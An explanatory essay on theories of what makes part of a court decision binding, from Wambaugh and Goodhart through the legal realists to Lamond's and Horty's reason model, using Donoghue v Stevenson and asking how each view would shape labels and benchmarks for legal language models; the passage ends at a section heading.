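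When a decision rests on two or more grounds, courts generally treat all of them as binding. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Woods v. Interstate Realty Co.* (1949) that none of them can be "relegated to the category of obiter dictum". In *Jacobs v London County Council* (1950), the House of Lords likewise refused to treat one of a judge's reasons as a dictum merely because he had given another. English law does let a judge offer an additional reason without making it binding. Mr Justice Devlin observed in a 1957 case about a circus elephant that judges sometimes intend this, and that later judges must work out from the language used whether they did.

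Wambaugh took an awkward middle position. He thought that a decision resting on two grounds has some authority on each, but not the strongest kind. If the court relied on one ground and never mentioned another that would also have worked, he considered the unmentioned ground irrelevant. But his test does not justify this distinction. If an unmentioned ground *C* would also have produced the judgment *J*, reversing the stated ground *A* might leave *J* standing too.

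### Counting reasons that were enough

The obvious repair is to count sufficient grounds as well as necessary ones. There are several ways to do this.

Leval also tests a proposition by reversing it, but he calls it a dictum if the reversal would change neither the judgment nor the reasoning that supports it. When a court gives two grounds, reversing either one changes the supporting reasoning, so neither is automatically a dictum. But Leval does not treat them as equal to a sole ground, because he thinks courts often give less attention to an unnecessary second ground. He also describes the boundary between holding and dictum as a zone in which some statements cannot be classified with confidence.

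In *Dicta and Article III* (1994), the legal scholar Michael Dorf borrowed from the rules on when a party may reopen an issue that a court has already decided. Those rules depend on whether the decision on the issue was essential to the judgment, and when an appeal court bases its decision on two grounds, both are conclusive. Dorf was mainly worried about overly narrow definitions of a holding. Leval credits him with showing that the Supreme Court has repeatedly escaped precedents it disliked by reducing them to their facts and result.

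In one of Dorf's examples, an appeals court rules that the trial judge should have excluded a coerced confession, but upholds the conviction because the mistake was harmless. The ruling on the confession went against the side that won, and reversing it would not free the defendant. Dorf counts it as a holding because it was essential to how the court decided the case. Abramowicz and Stearns agree that it is a holding but think that calling it "essential" assumes what Dorf set out to show.

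Abramowicz and Stearns call a proposition supportive if it is necessary or sufficient for the judgment, or for another supportive proposition. They apply this definition to *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), in which a medical school had reserved 16 of its 100 places for specified minority groups. Justice Powell, whose opinion they treat as controlling, wrote that student diversity was a goal important enough to justify considering race, but that a quota hindered genuine diversity. To decide for Bakke, a white applicant, Powell had to reject the school's diversity defence. The finding about quotas was sufficient for that, so it is supportive. The finding that diversity was an important enough goal is not supportive, because it favoured the losing side and Powell could have left it out without affecting anything else. Universities nevertheless relied on that finding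 for the next 25 years.

Their final definition is looser. A holding consists of the propositions along the court's "chosen decisional path or paths" that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. They compare the path to a journey north that includes some turns south, so a finding in the loser's favour may count if it is a step toward the result. The definition can therefore include Dorf's coerced confession example, and perhaps Powell's finding on diversity.

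The drawback is that the result no longer limits how broad a holding can be. The neighbour principle was more than sufficient for Donoghue's claim to proceed, and so was any wider rule. Abramowicz and Stearns accept that judges may choose a broader path than they need. They rely on the words "actually decided" to exclude abstract reasoning, so a judge who draws on Kant does not make Kant's philosophy binding. On that basis, the neighbour principle is probably dictum and the manufacturer's duty is the holding, but a reader has to judge whether Lord Atkin decided the principle or only reasoned from it. Applying the definition also requires knowing which opinion controls, which is much of the problem in *Donoghue*.

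A rule that binds later courts to the reasoning a court chose for its result matches how courts treat decisions with two independent grounds far better than strict necessity does. But if judges can choose how broadly to reason, they can also make a good deal of law that the dispute did not call for, which Leval looked to the result to prevent.

### A label that no sentence contains

If only what the result required is binding, an annotator has to label whether the outcome required a given proposition, which the opinion may never state. An annotator who treats the court's stated rule as binding can often just mark a sentence.

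Leval illustrates this with an imaginary card-game dispute. The plaintiff has three jacks and the defendant has two queens. The court decides for the plaintiff, writing that queens beat jacks when held in equal numbers, but that three of a kind always beats a pair. The remark about queens and jacks is a dictum. In a dispute between a pair of queens and a pair of jacks, the same remark would be the holding. A classifier that sees only the sentence must give it the same label in both cases, so one of the labels will be wrong.

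Vocabulary is therefore less useful here than it was for Grundler and colleagues. Phrases like "we hold" are poor evidence, since on this view a judge cannot make a remark binding by announcing that it is. Leval adds that when a later court writes that an earlier one "held" something, the later court often means only that the earlier one wrote it. A model trained on labels from such sentences would learn partly from judges' loose usage.

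To judge which propositions the result required, a model would need to know the outcome, the stage the case had reached, and the points in dispute. In *Donoghue*, for example, the Lords were only assuming the facts, so nothing they wrote about whether Stevenson had actually been careless could have been necessary to the result. The model would also need to work out how the court's propositions support one another and which judges accepted each one. The computer scientist Karl Branting took up this problem in 1993, modelling a ratio as a series of reasoning steps that link abstract legal concepts to one another or to the facts.

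With the argument laid out this way, the model could reverse one proposition and check whether the judgment still followed. This would sometimes require law from outside the opinion. To determine whether Donoghue could have won without a general duty on manufacturers, the model would need to establish whether the exception for dangerous articles could have covered ginger beer. A checker that only compares a summary with the source text could not confirm the answer.

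The developer must also decide what stays fixed when the proposition is reversed, and which changes count. If the rest of the opinion stays fixed and only a change in the judgment counts, two grounds that would each support the judgment alone are both labelled "dictum", because reversing either one leaves the judgment the same. If a change in the supporting reasoning also counts, as Leval proposes, both can be labelled "holding". If the model may also consider grounds the court never mentioned, hardly any general statement qualifies as holding. Two annotators who read an opinion the same way could still label it differently because they had made different choices on these points.

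The choice of definition matters little in simple cases. Abramowicz and Stearns grant that the necessity definition works when a case has one issue and only one argument leads from the facts to the judgment. A developer could write short artificial opinions of that kind, like the card game, and vary the facts so that the same sentence is binding in some opinions and not in others. This would test whether a model can follow the role a statement plays in an argument. A high score would not show that the model could identify the holding of *Donoghue*, because lawyers who understand the argument in that case still get different answers when they apply these tests for a holding.

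## The view that later courts decide what a case stands for

The American legal realists, a loose group of law professors and judges writing mostly in the 1920s and 1930s, thought a case stands for whatever later courts take it to stand for. On this view, a lawyer cannot settle the question by reading the opinion, either by looking for the stated rule or by asking what the result required. Whether the rule in *Donoghue* covers soap, vans or houses, for example, depends on how later courts apply it.

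### What the realists argued

*A Return to Stare Decisis* (1928), by the American law professor Herman Oliphant, gives the example of a woman who promises to marry a man. Her father persuades her to break the promise, and a court rules that the father owes the man nothing. The ruling could mean that fathers may persuade their daughters to break engagements. It could also mean that parents may do so with sons or daughters, that anyone may persuade anyone to break an engagement, or that anyone may persuade anyone to break any promise. All of these propositions fit the result, so the result alone cannot show which is the rule.

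Oliphant did not trust the judge's words to show what a case stands for either. He thought courts were better at responding to facts than at explaining their responses. One example was a set of old cases on promises not to compete, which lawyers thought contradicted one another. When he ignored the opinions and sorted the cases by their facts, the conflict disappeared. Courts had refused to enforce the promises employees made to employers, but had enforced those the seller of a business made to the buyer.

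Karl Llewellyn's *The Bramble Bush* (1930) describes two ways a later court can read a precedent. On the strict reading, the later court re-examines the facts and the procedural question, and limits the earlier ruling to them. Taken to an extreme, this leaves a rule that applies only to "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars". On the loose reading, the earlier court settled every point on which it chose to rest its decision, however broad or unnecessary the point.

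The strict reading is close to the view that only what the result required binds, and the loose reading is close to the view that the stated rule binds. Llewellyn thought the two readings contradicted each other but that courts used both. Judges read a precedent strictly when they want to escape it and loosely when they want to build on it, sometimes doing both in a single opinion. Llewellyn told students to work out the broadest rule a willing court could take from each case and the narrowest an unwilling court would have to accept. Whichever a later court chose would be "respectable, traditionally sound, dogmatically correct".

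Edward Levi (1973), in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, an extract from a 1948 article, described how rules change over a series of cases. A judge sees a similarity between a new case and an old one, states the rule that the old case implies, and applies it to the new case. Because the later judge states the rule, it can change each time someone applies it. The later judge may even decide that a fact the earlier judge thought important is irrelevant.

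Levi's main example was the old exception for articles dangerous in themselves. Courts first applied it to things like loaded guns and mislabelled poison, then argued over whether it covered a scaffold and a coffee urn. In 1916 New York's highest court applied it to a car with a defective wheel, reasoning that a thing is dangerous if careless manufacture would make it so, and by then the exception had largely replaced the rule.

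### Donoghue after 1932

English law widened *Donoghue* in much the way Levi described. Lord Thankerton had stressed that Stevenson sealed his bottles. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), a man got dermatitis from chemicals left in his woollen underwear, which had not been sealed. The Privy Council allowed his claim, reasoning that *Donoghue* depended on the product reaching the user with the defect it had when it left the manufacturer, and not on the seal.

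In *Stennett v Hancock* (1939), part of a lorry's wheel came off and hit a pedestrian, and a High Court judge held the careless repairer liable, although Lord Atkin's proposition about manufacturers did not literally cover repairers. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), the Court of Appeal held lift repairers liable to a visitor who was hurt when the lift fell. Courts took longer to extend *Donoghue* to houses, and in 1936 a High Court judge refused to apply it to a builder whose ceiling collapsed.

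In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged a yacht. The owners sued the government department responsible. Lord Reid wrote that the neighbour principle ought to apply unless there was a good reason to exclude it. The House of Lords went further in *Anns v Merton* (1977) by accepting that a local council could be liable to people living in flats with inadequate foundations. In 1990 the House overruled *Anns* and returned to a more cautious approach.

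A label for what *Donoghue* stands for would therefore need a date. In 1933 a cautious lawyer would have said the case was about manufacturers. In 1978 the same lawyer would have said it stood for the neighbour principle, and after 1990 would have added some warnings.

A rule theorist can explain this history differently. The House of Lords could make law itself, so it could adopt the neighbour principle in 1970 whatever *Donoghue* had held. Lord Reid's speech gives this reading some support, because he seems more persuaded by Lord Atkin than bound to follow him. He wrote that when a new point arises, a court should ask whether recognised principles apply to it, not whether earlier authority covers it.

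### Citations as free labels

The realist view suits machine learning because courts have already labelled the data. Each later opinion that cites a case records what that court took the case to mean, and there are millions of citations. American judges often summarise the cited case in a parenthetical, and researchers built CaseHOLD, a widely used test for legal models, from these summaries.

British judges often cite earlier cases by paragraph number. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026) uses those numbers to test whether a model can match a passage in a judgment to the paragraph of the earlier case that the judge cited. It replaces the citations in the passage with placeholders so that the model cannot read off the answer. It also excludes citations to cases missing from the National Archives collection, which has gaps in the periods and courts it covers.

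Valvoda and Ray built an early system on this idea in *From Case Law to Ratio Decidendi* (2018). They hypothesized that judges who cite a particular paragraph mostly do so for the binding law in it. An earlier system had looked for principles in citing paragraphs, where a judge restates the law of a previous case, but a program has trouble telling a restated principle from the judge's own. So Valvoda and Ray followed the citation back to the older case and looked for a statement of principle in the cited paragraph.

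They tried this on *Stack v Dowden* (2007), in which the House of Lords divided a house between an unmarried couple who had separated. They marked by hand which of its 158 paragraphs contained ratio, using Wambaugh's test of reversing a proposition, and found 34. They then went through 41 later cases that cited *Stack*, and found that these cited 72 of its paragraphs, 62 of which stated a principle. Treating these 62 as the ratio matched the hand marking for 76% of all the paragraphs, with a kappa of 0.45. For comparison, they treated as ratio the paragraphs of *Stack* that state a principle while citing earlier cases. Accuracy fell to 68% and kappa to 0.06, barely better than chance.

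The accuracy figures overstate how well the method works. Only 34 paragraphs contained ratio, so a program that always answered "no ratio" would have been right 78% of the time. Kappa corrects for this, and 0.45 indicates a real but moderate link. The published figures imply that the 62 paragraphs included 29 of the 34 that contained ratio, plus 33 that did not. Some mistakes arose because judges cited *Stack* for its facts, and others because they cited Lord Neuberger, who had rejected the majority's reasoning but whose explanations they found useful.

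The comparison is also narrow, because the paragraphs that did badly were those in which *Stack* discusses older cases, not those in which later judges discuss *Stack*. The study therefore does not show whether a later judge's summary of a case is a worse guide than the paragraph the judge cites.

Valvoda and Ray then automated the method. One program learned from sentences in 50 law reports to recognise statements of principle, and was 96% accurate. Another searched for references such as "para 32", and used the names of the case and its judges to decide whether the reference was to *Stack*. It found 64 of the 72 cited paragraphs. Together the programs identified the ratio with 72% accuracy. The 72% figure comes from one case, which they chose partly because courts cite it so often, and they called the work preliminary.

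A realist would also object to how Valvoda and Ray scored their results. They used later citations to find the ratio, but Wambaugh's test to check whether they had found it. If later courts consistently treat a paragraph as law, a realist has no reason to reject it as ratio just because the outcome of the case did not require it.

### Labels from judges' citation signals

Citations can also show whether a judge relies on a case or resists it. American judges put signals such as "see", "cf." or "but see" before citations, following definitions in the Bluebook, a citation manual. *𝛿-Stance* (Gupta, Rice and O'Connor, 2025) uses these signals to label about 2.27 million examples from US opinions. Each example contains the judge's argument before the citation, the parenthetical summarising the cited case, and a score from +3 (strong support) to −3 (direct contradiction) based on the signal.

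In one example, a Connecticut court considered whether a defendant must show harm after the government intrudes on confidential communications with a lawyer. The court cited one case with "see", which the researchers scored +2, and another with "cf.", which they scored +1. It cited a third, which did not require the defendant to show harm, with "but see", which they scored −2.

Without extra training, OpenAI's GPT-4o was fairly good at telling support from opposition, with F1 scores of around 0.8, but poor at choosing among all nine signals, scoring below 0.4 on each. Smaller models that the researchers trained on the data did better on most signals, but scored below 0.5 on all but one. The signals may be part of the difficulty, since judges may apply them subjectively, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Judges also seem to have kept using "see" as before when the Bluebook changed its definition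 in 1996.

Only about 1.5% of the examples have a negative signal, because judges usually discuss contrary cases in the text instead. A model trained on all of the data would learn mostly from examples of judges using precedents they welcomed, which, according to Llewellyn, judges read loosely. The researchers avoided the imbalance by training on equal numbers of examples with each signal.

A signal also does not show how broadly the judge read the cited case. The Connecticut judge who wrote "but see" may have thought the third case held exactly what its own court claimed, and disagreed with that holding.

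### Whether models notice that a precedent is dead

If later courts decide what a case stands for, a model has to recognise when they decide that a case no longer has authority. The simplest version of this task is to recognise a sentence that overrules an earlier case. Thayer, deLevie and colleagues built a set of 2,400 sentences for this, and attorneys selected the ones that overrule. They estimated that fewer than 1% of cases overrule another, usually in a single sentence.

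Working from the whole opinion is harder. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions, covering 236 overrulings, and asked which case or cases each decision had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on those before 1882. Models sometimes named only one of two overruled cases, or named a case that the Court had merely discussed. Newer models would probably do better, but this was the easy form of the problem, because the Court had expressly overruled a case in every example.

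Models also have to find the later decision. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tested whether models could check everyday claims about Supreme Court law, some of which relied on overruled cases. GPT-4o did worse with web search than without it, often because it retrieved cases that were only loosely relevant. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that models struggle to tell useful legal citations from misleading ones, and that larger models were more likely to rely on the misleading ones.

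Courts can also weaken a case without overruling it. Llewellyn thought that confining a case to its particular facts was in effect a polite way of overruling it. Demir and Canbaz (2025), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested whether models could identify what a later court had done to an earlier case, using 239 citations, most of them critical. The best score was 79% with five broad categories and 68% with finer ones. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65% on the broad categories. Demir and Canbaz excluded citations on which experts might reasonably disagree, but their answer key still allowed more than one label for 46 of the 239.

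### Objections and the realists' replies

Lower courts must follow a new decision at once, before any court has cited it. Valvoda and Ray accept that their method cannot work on such a case. It doesn't work much better on old cases that courts rarely cite, and citations are very unevenly distributed. In 𝛿-Stance, judges cited each of the eight most cited cases more than a thousand times, mostly for procedural standards such as when a court may decide a lawsuit without a trial.

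The realists reply that a lawyer can predict what later courts will do. Llewellyn told students to consider the judges, the trend of decisions and the line of business. A developer could train a model on how courts treated older cases and have it predict how they will treat a new one, but might wait years to find out whether the prediction was right.

Another objection is that judges cite a case for their own purposes, which can affect how they describe it. Llewellyn made this point himself, so it is an objection to using citations as labels rather than to his description of courts. In *Donoghue*, Lord Thankerton and Lord Macmillan gave different accounts of *Mullen*, so one later decision produced two conflicting labels. Using many citations reduces the effect of any one judge's motives, but not the effect of a motive that most judges share.

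The most serious objection is that this view gives no guidance to a judge who has to follow the precedent. A trial judge in 1933 who must decide the van driver's claim against the repairer needs to know what *Donoghue* requires, and the view's answer is that it will require whatever the judge decides. If that were true, the judge could not misread the case, and a higher court would have no misreading to correct.

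The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued similarly in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a scorer's ruling in a game may be final, but the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. In his lecture on precedent, Leggatt asked how it can be right to follow an unjust decision, since doing so extends the injustice. That question would hardly arise if judges could always read the decision as standing for something better.

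Realists can reply that they always thought judges were constrained. Price (2007), in *A Constitutional Significance for Precedent*, notes that Llewellyn called it "flatly illegitimate" for an American appeals court to knowingly ignore a closely similar precedent. Llewellyn's advice to look for what an unwilling court cannot get around also assumes that every case has some minimum force. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that legal doctrine, professional craft and a sense of what suits the type of situation keep appeals courts fairly predictable. Levi expected the later judge to try to see the law as a fairly consistent whole.

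These replies defend the realists against the charge that their view leaves precedent constraining no one, but they also weaken the claim that later courts decide what a case stands for. If a court can act illegitimately towards a precedent, the precedent required something before that court ruled. The realist account is most convincing as a description of how the law changes and as advice to lawyers predicting what courts will do, but it helps a judge much less in deciding what to do.

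A higher court's earlier interpretation of a precedent does help a judge. A trial judge hearing a claim against a careless repairer in 1942 had to follow the Court of Appeal's decision in *Haseldine*, whether or not it was the best reading of *Donoghue*. A developer could imitate this by taking labels only from courts that bind the court in question and dating each label. But the Court of Appeal had no such label when it decided *Haseldine* in 1941. The Privy Council's decision in *Grant* and the High Court's in *Stennett* did not bind it, so it had to work out for itself what *Donoghue* required.

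## The view that precedents bind through the reasons they rank

In *Haseldine*, the Court of Appeal had to work out how *Donoghue*, a case about ginger beer, bore on a careless lift repairer. Most lawyers would say the court was looking for the rule in *Donoghue*. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond argued in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) that precedents do not lay down rules. In his view, the earlier court weighed the reasons on each side of one dispute. Later courts must accept that it weighed them correctly, but may weigh any new reasons themselves.

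### Lamond's argument

The barnoldlaw blog post *Rules and Precedents* (2024) reproduces the introduction to Lamond's article. Lamond describes a conventional view on which the ratio is a rule that binds every later case within its scope, and distinguishing is a limited power to modify that rule. He calls distinguishing the "fundamental stumbling block" for this view.

Lamond thinks the ratio identifies the features of a case that, in the context of its other facts, gave the court enough reason for its result. The ratio does not settle what should happen when the facts differ. A later court must treat the earlier case as correctly decided on its facts, and then either follow or distinguish it. The later court makes that choice by assessing the merits itself, rather than asking what the earlier court would have done.

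In the trust example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists three facts that favored the first recipient: the trustee had good title to the property and the power to transfer it, and she took it in good faith. The court still made her return it. For Lamond, the case settles that receiving trust property in breach of trust, without paying, is a stronger reason to return it than those three facts are to keep it. Nobody in that case had relied on the gift, so a second court that lets a recipient keep the property because she relied on it does not contradict the first decision and has no rule to amend.

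Lamond adds that his account explains why common-law judges pay close attention to facts and why the ratio has no fixed wording. Rule theorists think the purpose of precedent is to settle the law so that people and courts know where they stand, while Lamond thinks it is to give courts shared starting points without giving judges the power to legislate. His account gives courts less guidance than a rule would. Judge Burke's trial courts wanted to know how close a claimant had to be to an accident. Under Lamond's account, they would learn which reasons outweighed the others in one case and would have to weigh the reasons in the next case themselves.

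### Horty's reason model

In 2011 the philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal theory, the reason model. It uses factors, a concept from earlier research on AI and law. A factor is a legally significant fact that favours one side.

A case is written as ⟨*X*, *R*, *s*⟩, where *X* is the set of factors present, *s* is the side that won, and *R* is the winning reason, meaning the factors the court relied on. Let *W* be the factors in *X* that favour the winner and *L* those that favour the loser. *R* must be a subset of *W*, but it can be much smaller, because courts often rely on only some of the factors in the winner's favour.

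- **Ranking.** The decision ranks *V* above *U*, written *U* < *V*, whenever *U* ⊆ *L* and *R* ⊆ *V*. Here *V* is any set of factors favouring the winner's side. If *R* outweighed everything the loser had, it also outweighed any part of it, and *R* with further support would have outweighed it too.
- **Consistency.** A collection of cases is inconsistent if, for some *U* and *V*, it yields both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U*.
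- **Constraint.** A court may decide a new case for either side, on any reason present in the facts, if adding its decision leaves the collection consistent. If every reason available to one side would create a conflict, the other side must win.

These definitions reduce to a short test. In the new case, let *W*′ be the factors favouring the side that won the precedent, and *L*′ those favouring the side that lost it. The court must reach the same result as the precedent exactly when

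*R* ⊆ *W*′ and *L*′ ⊆ *L*.

A precedent binds a later court when the winning reason is present again and the side that lost has no new factors in its favor. A single new factor for that side leaves the court free to decide differently.

### A crocodile, a python and some dogs

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the example of an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The passenger sues for discrimination. The factor *restrained* (the animal is on a leash or in a cage) favours the passenger, and the factor *risk* (the animal threatens safety or hygiene) favours the airline. The airline wins because of the risk, so the decision ranks risk above restraint, written {restrained} < {risk}.

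Suppose another passenger wants to bring a caged python that also poses a risk. Risk, the reason that won in the crocodile case, is present again, and the passenger's only favorable factor is restraint, which lost. A ruling for the passenger would have to rest on restraint. That would rank restraint above risk ({risk} < {restrained}) and contradict the crocodile case, so the court must find for the airline.

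The next case involves a leashed dog that poses a risk but is also the passenger's assistance animal. The factor *assistance* favours the passenger and was absent from the crocodile case, so the court may distinguish that case or follow it. If the court finds for the passenger, it must rely on *assistance*, since restraint alone was not enough in the crocodile case. That decision would give {risk} < {assistance}, which is consistent with the earlier ranking.

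Distinguishing the crocodile case also created a new constraint. When a passenger arrives with an unleashed assistance dog that poses a risk, the airline has no factor in its favor that it lacked in the previous dog case, so the court must find for the passenger.

### The result model

Horty also described a stricter test for when a precedent controls, called the result model, which ignores the court's explanation. A court must reach the same result only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side:

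*W* ⊆ *W*′ and *L*′ ⊆ *L*.

The test replaces the winning reason *R* with *W*, everything that favoured the winner. Mullins connects this model with Goodhart's method of joining the material facts to the result. The table covers a situation in which courts have already decided the crocodile case and the leashed dog case.

| New dispute | For the passenger | For the airline | Reason model | Result model |
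|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caged python | restrained | risk | Airline must win | Airline must win |
| Unleashed assistance dog | assistance | risk | Passenger must win | Either may win |
| Leashed assistance dog, airline not told in advance | restrained, assistance | risk, no notice | Either may win | Either may win |

The models differ only on the unleashed dog. The earlier court relied on *assistance* alone, which is enough for the reason model. But the earlier dog was leashed, so the new passenger's case is weaker than the one that won.

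Both models assume a consistent set of precedents, which real courts may not have. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example from trade secret law, in which one plaintiff wins and another with a stronger claim loses. The result model then requires a third court to decide for both sides. That court needs something outside the model, such as the rules on which courts must follow which.

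### What the House of Lords ranked in Donoghue

If Lord Atkin's narrow proposition is the winning reason, it rests on three factors in Donoghue's favour: Stevenson sent out his product in a form meant to reach the consumer unchanged, nobody had a reasonable chance to inspect it on the way, and he knew that carelessness in preparing it would cause injury. Three factors favoured Stevenson: he had no contract with Donoghue, ginger beer is not dangerous in itself, and Donoghue did not claim that Stevenson knew about the snail. On this reading, the House of Lords ranked Donoghue's factors above Stevenson's.

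On this view, both earlier sample summaries of *Donoghue* are incomplete. Each states a duty, but neither mentions that the lack of a contract did not defeat it. A lawyer for the next manufacturer to be sued needs to know that, because it rules out the most obvious defence.

Whether *Donoghue* controls the van driver's claim against a careless repairer depends on which reason won in *Donoghue*. If it was Lord Atkin's narrow reason, *Donoghue* does not control the claim, because the repairer made and sold nothing. If it was that Stevenson ought to have foreseen harm to someone so closely affected, that reason is probably present again, and the repairer needs a new factor in his favour to win. The model takes the winning reason, *R*, as given, so it does not settle the choice between the narrow proposition and the neighbour principle.

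The model also needs one reason per case, but the three majority judges in *Donoghue* each gave their own. Lamond limited his article to cases with a single judgment resting on a single ground. A cautious reader could treat *Donoghue* as controlling only when the reasons of all three judges are present. The case would then cover only food or drink in a sealed container with no chance of inspection. That is narrower than any of the three speeches and excludes the woollen underwear in *Grant*.

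### A label with several parts

On this view, a training label is a record of the factors on each side, the winner, the winning reason and what that reason outweighed. For the crocodile case, an annotator would record that *restrained* favored the passenger, *risk* favored the airline, and the airline won because *risk* outweighed *restrained*. The opinion might not state all of this in any one sentence.

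A summary saying "the court held that an airline may refuse an animal that poses a safety risk" would be accurate, but it doesn't mention the cage, so the python's owner could still hope to win by citing the cage. A developer could catch this omission by scoring the fields separately. They could also describe a new dispute and ask the model whether the court is free to decide for either side, since the record determines the answer.

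The format handles decisions that rest on two independent grounds better than a strict necessity test does. An annotator can enter the case twice, with the same facts but a different winning reason each time, and both entries constrain later courts.

### Factor comparison by language models

Most experiments with factors concern American trade secret law, because a catalogue of factors already exists for it. CATO, a program from the 1990s for teaching students to argue from cases, has 26 factors that legal experts drew from decided cases. For example, *security measures* favours the plaintiff who owned the information, and *information reverse-engineerable* favours the defendant accused of taking it.

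Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, used the catalogue to test whether models can compare cases. They generated pairs of imaginary cases, each made up of four factors, and a program worked out the correct answers from formal rules. They tested the models on three tasks with 253 items each.

In the first task, the AI models listed the distinctions between a precedent and a new case. A distinction was either a factor that had helped the precedent's winner and was missing from the new case, or a new factor that helped the side that had lost. All the models got every item right. The task is close to a complete test of the result model of precedent, under which a precedent controls a new case exactly when there are no distinctions between them.

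The second task asked how a lawyer could argue about one distinction between a precedent and a new case. Suppose the defendant in the precedent used invasive techniques to get the information, and the new defendant deceived the plaintiff instead. The plaintiff can downplay the difference because both facts suggest improper means. The researchers gave the models a diagram linking factors to broader concerns such as improper means. GPT-5 answered 92% of the items correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65%.

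In the third task, the model had to list every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer could emphasise and the other side could not downplay. The best score was 34%, from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11%, and a version of Qwen3 without the extended reasoning scored zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrongly treated the fact that the two products were identical as significant. It did not account for another factor in the precedent, invasive techniques, which supported the same broader issue.

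The scoring accounts for some of the drop, since one wrong item made the whole list wrong. But two cases with four factors each have at most eight distinctions, and a model that judged each one correctly 92% of the time would get all eight right about half the time. GPT-5 did worse. Models also reasoned at greater length when they got the answer wrong. On the second task, GPT-5's reasoning averaged 4,456 units of text for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones.

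These scores are from 2025 models, and the experiment's design matters more than the numbers for anyone who wants to use the view today. Zhang and colleagues gave the models lists of factors, so the models did not have to find them in an opinion. The researchers also represented each precedent as factors and an outcome, without a winning reason, so the experiment did not test what distinguishes Horty's reason model from the result model. The answer key is based on what the formal rules imply, which may differ from what a trade secrets lawyer would argue.

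Finding factors in text is a separate skill. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for the 26 CATO factors inside three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They had a language model write short passages that each expressed one factor, and two others check the labels. A blind human audit confirmed 217 of 220 labels. They trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. For every factor in every model, the classifier ranked passages containing the factor above the others almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.998, where 0.5 is chance.

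However, a classifier that used only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result may reflect vocabulary as much as legal understanding. The passages were two to four sentences long, while real opinions discuss several factors together, some of them disputed, with the evidence scattered throughout. In the smallest model, the single internal feature that best detected *could be reverse-engineered* was also the best for *was reverse-engineered*, which hints that the model does not separate the two. The distinction matters in law because a defendant may be able to prove the first and not the second.

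### Choosing the factors

The legal experts who wrote the CATO catalogue had largely decided which facts count as factors before any model was given a case. Nobody has a standard catalogue for every area of law, and drawing one up raises Simpson's objection to Goodhart again, that a fact counts as a factor only in light of some legal principle. Someone must decide whether Stevenson's factor was *drink*, *product* or *article in circulation*, and the broader the description, the more cases the ranking covers.

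Even the decision to record an absence can change the outcome. Under the reason model, the airline must carry the unleashed assistance dog because *risk* is the only factor on the airline's side. If the annotator adds *unrestrained* as a factor for the airline, the court is free to rule either way. Mullins warns that no general policy on recording absences will work. The lack of a leash plausibly favours the airline, but not having bribed the plaintiff's employee does not favour a defendant. The CATO catalogue also treats absences case by case, with a factor for *no security measures* but none for the absence of a bribe.

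In the basic model, a factor is also either present or absent, so if a crocodile and a terrier both pose a risk, the model treats the risk as the same. Other versions allow degrees, but degrees give annotators more to disagree about.

### Whether this is a rule with exceptions

A rule theorist could restate the crocodile case as "an airline may refuse an animal that poses a risk" and the dog case as adding "unless it is an assistance animal". As in the trust example, the narrowed rule must still give the right result in the first case. The exception "unless it is an assistance animal" meets this requirement, but "unless it is restrained" does not, because the crocodile was restrained too. In this example, the restated rule allows and forbids exactly what the reason model does.

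Horty accepts that his model can be stated in terms of rules, as long as the rules are defeasible, meaning that they can give way to stronger reasons. In *No Reasons* (2018), the law professor Mark McBride argues that Lamond misdescribed Raz's version of the rule account in important ways, and questions the core of Lamond's alternative.

The two accounts still differ in whether a label stays correct after later cases. The rule about risky animals needs rewriting after the dog case, but {restrained} < {risk} remains correct. On this view, distinguishing a precedent only adds to the ranking, so it does not partially overrule the precedent.

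Courts do sometimes remove part of a ranking, though. Faced with the unleashed dog, a court might say that the earlier passenger won because the dog was an assistance animal *and* on a leash, although the earlier court mentioned only the first. Mullins cites a former English doctrine that an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided it by reading the old cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity. Lamond counts this as a second way of distinguishing, and thinks it seldom matters whether lawyers call it that or reinterpretation. Horty calls it implied overruling.

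If courts may freely enlarge winning reasons, they can expand each one until it includes everything in the winner's favour. *R* then equals *W*, and Mullins proves that the reason model becomes identical to the result model. The court's stated reason would no longer bind anyone, and annotators would not need a field for it.

Mullins answers that reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling, and that probably only courts with the power to overrule may do it. A trial judge would still have to accept the stated reason. Even for a court that can overrule, a reason becomes harder to narrow as it is applied. Suppose a second court had found for the owner of an unleashed assistance dog, relying on *assistance* alone and citing the first dog case. A later court could no longer narrow the reason behind both decisions to leashed assistance dogs, because the second dog had no leash. It could reinterpret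 the first case alone, but Mullins thinks that would look opportunistic. An annotator labelling the first dog case would have much better evidence of its winning reason after the second case.

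## The view that a case often has more than one defensible holding

An annotator who records *Donoghue* as a set of factors has to choose among *drink*, *product* and *article in circulation*. The legal philosopher Julius Stone thought that logic could not settle such a choice. In *The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi* (1959), he argued that one decision usually fits many rules, which would lead to different results in later cases. He was attacking Goodhart's method of joining the material facts to the result, but his argument also challenges the assumption that an opinion contains a single holding.

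### Counting the rules in Donoghue

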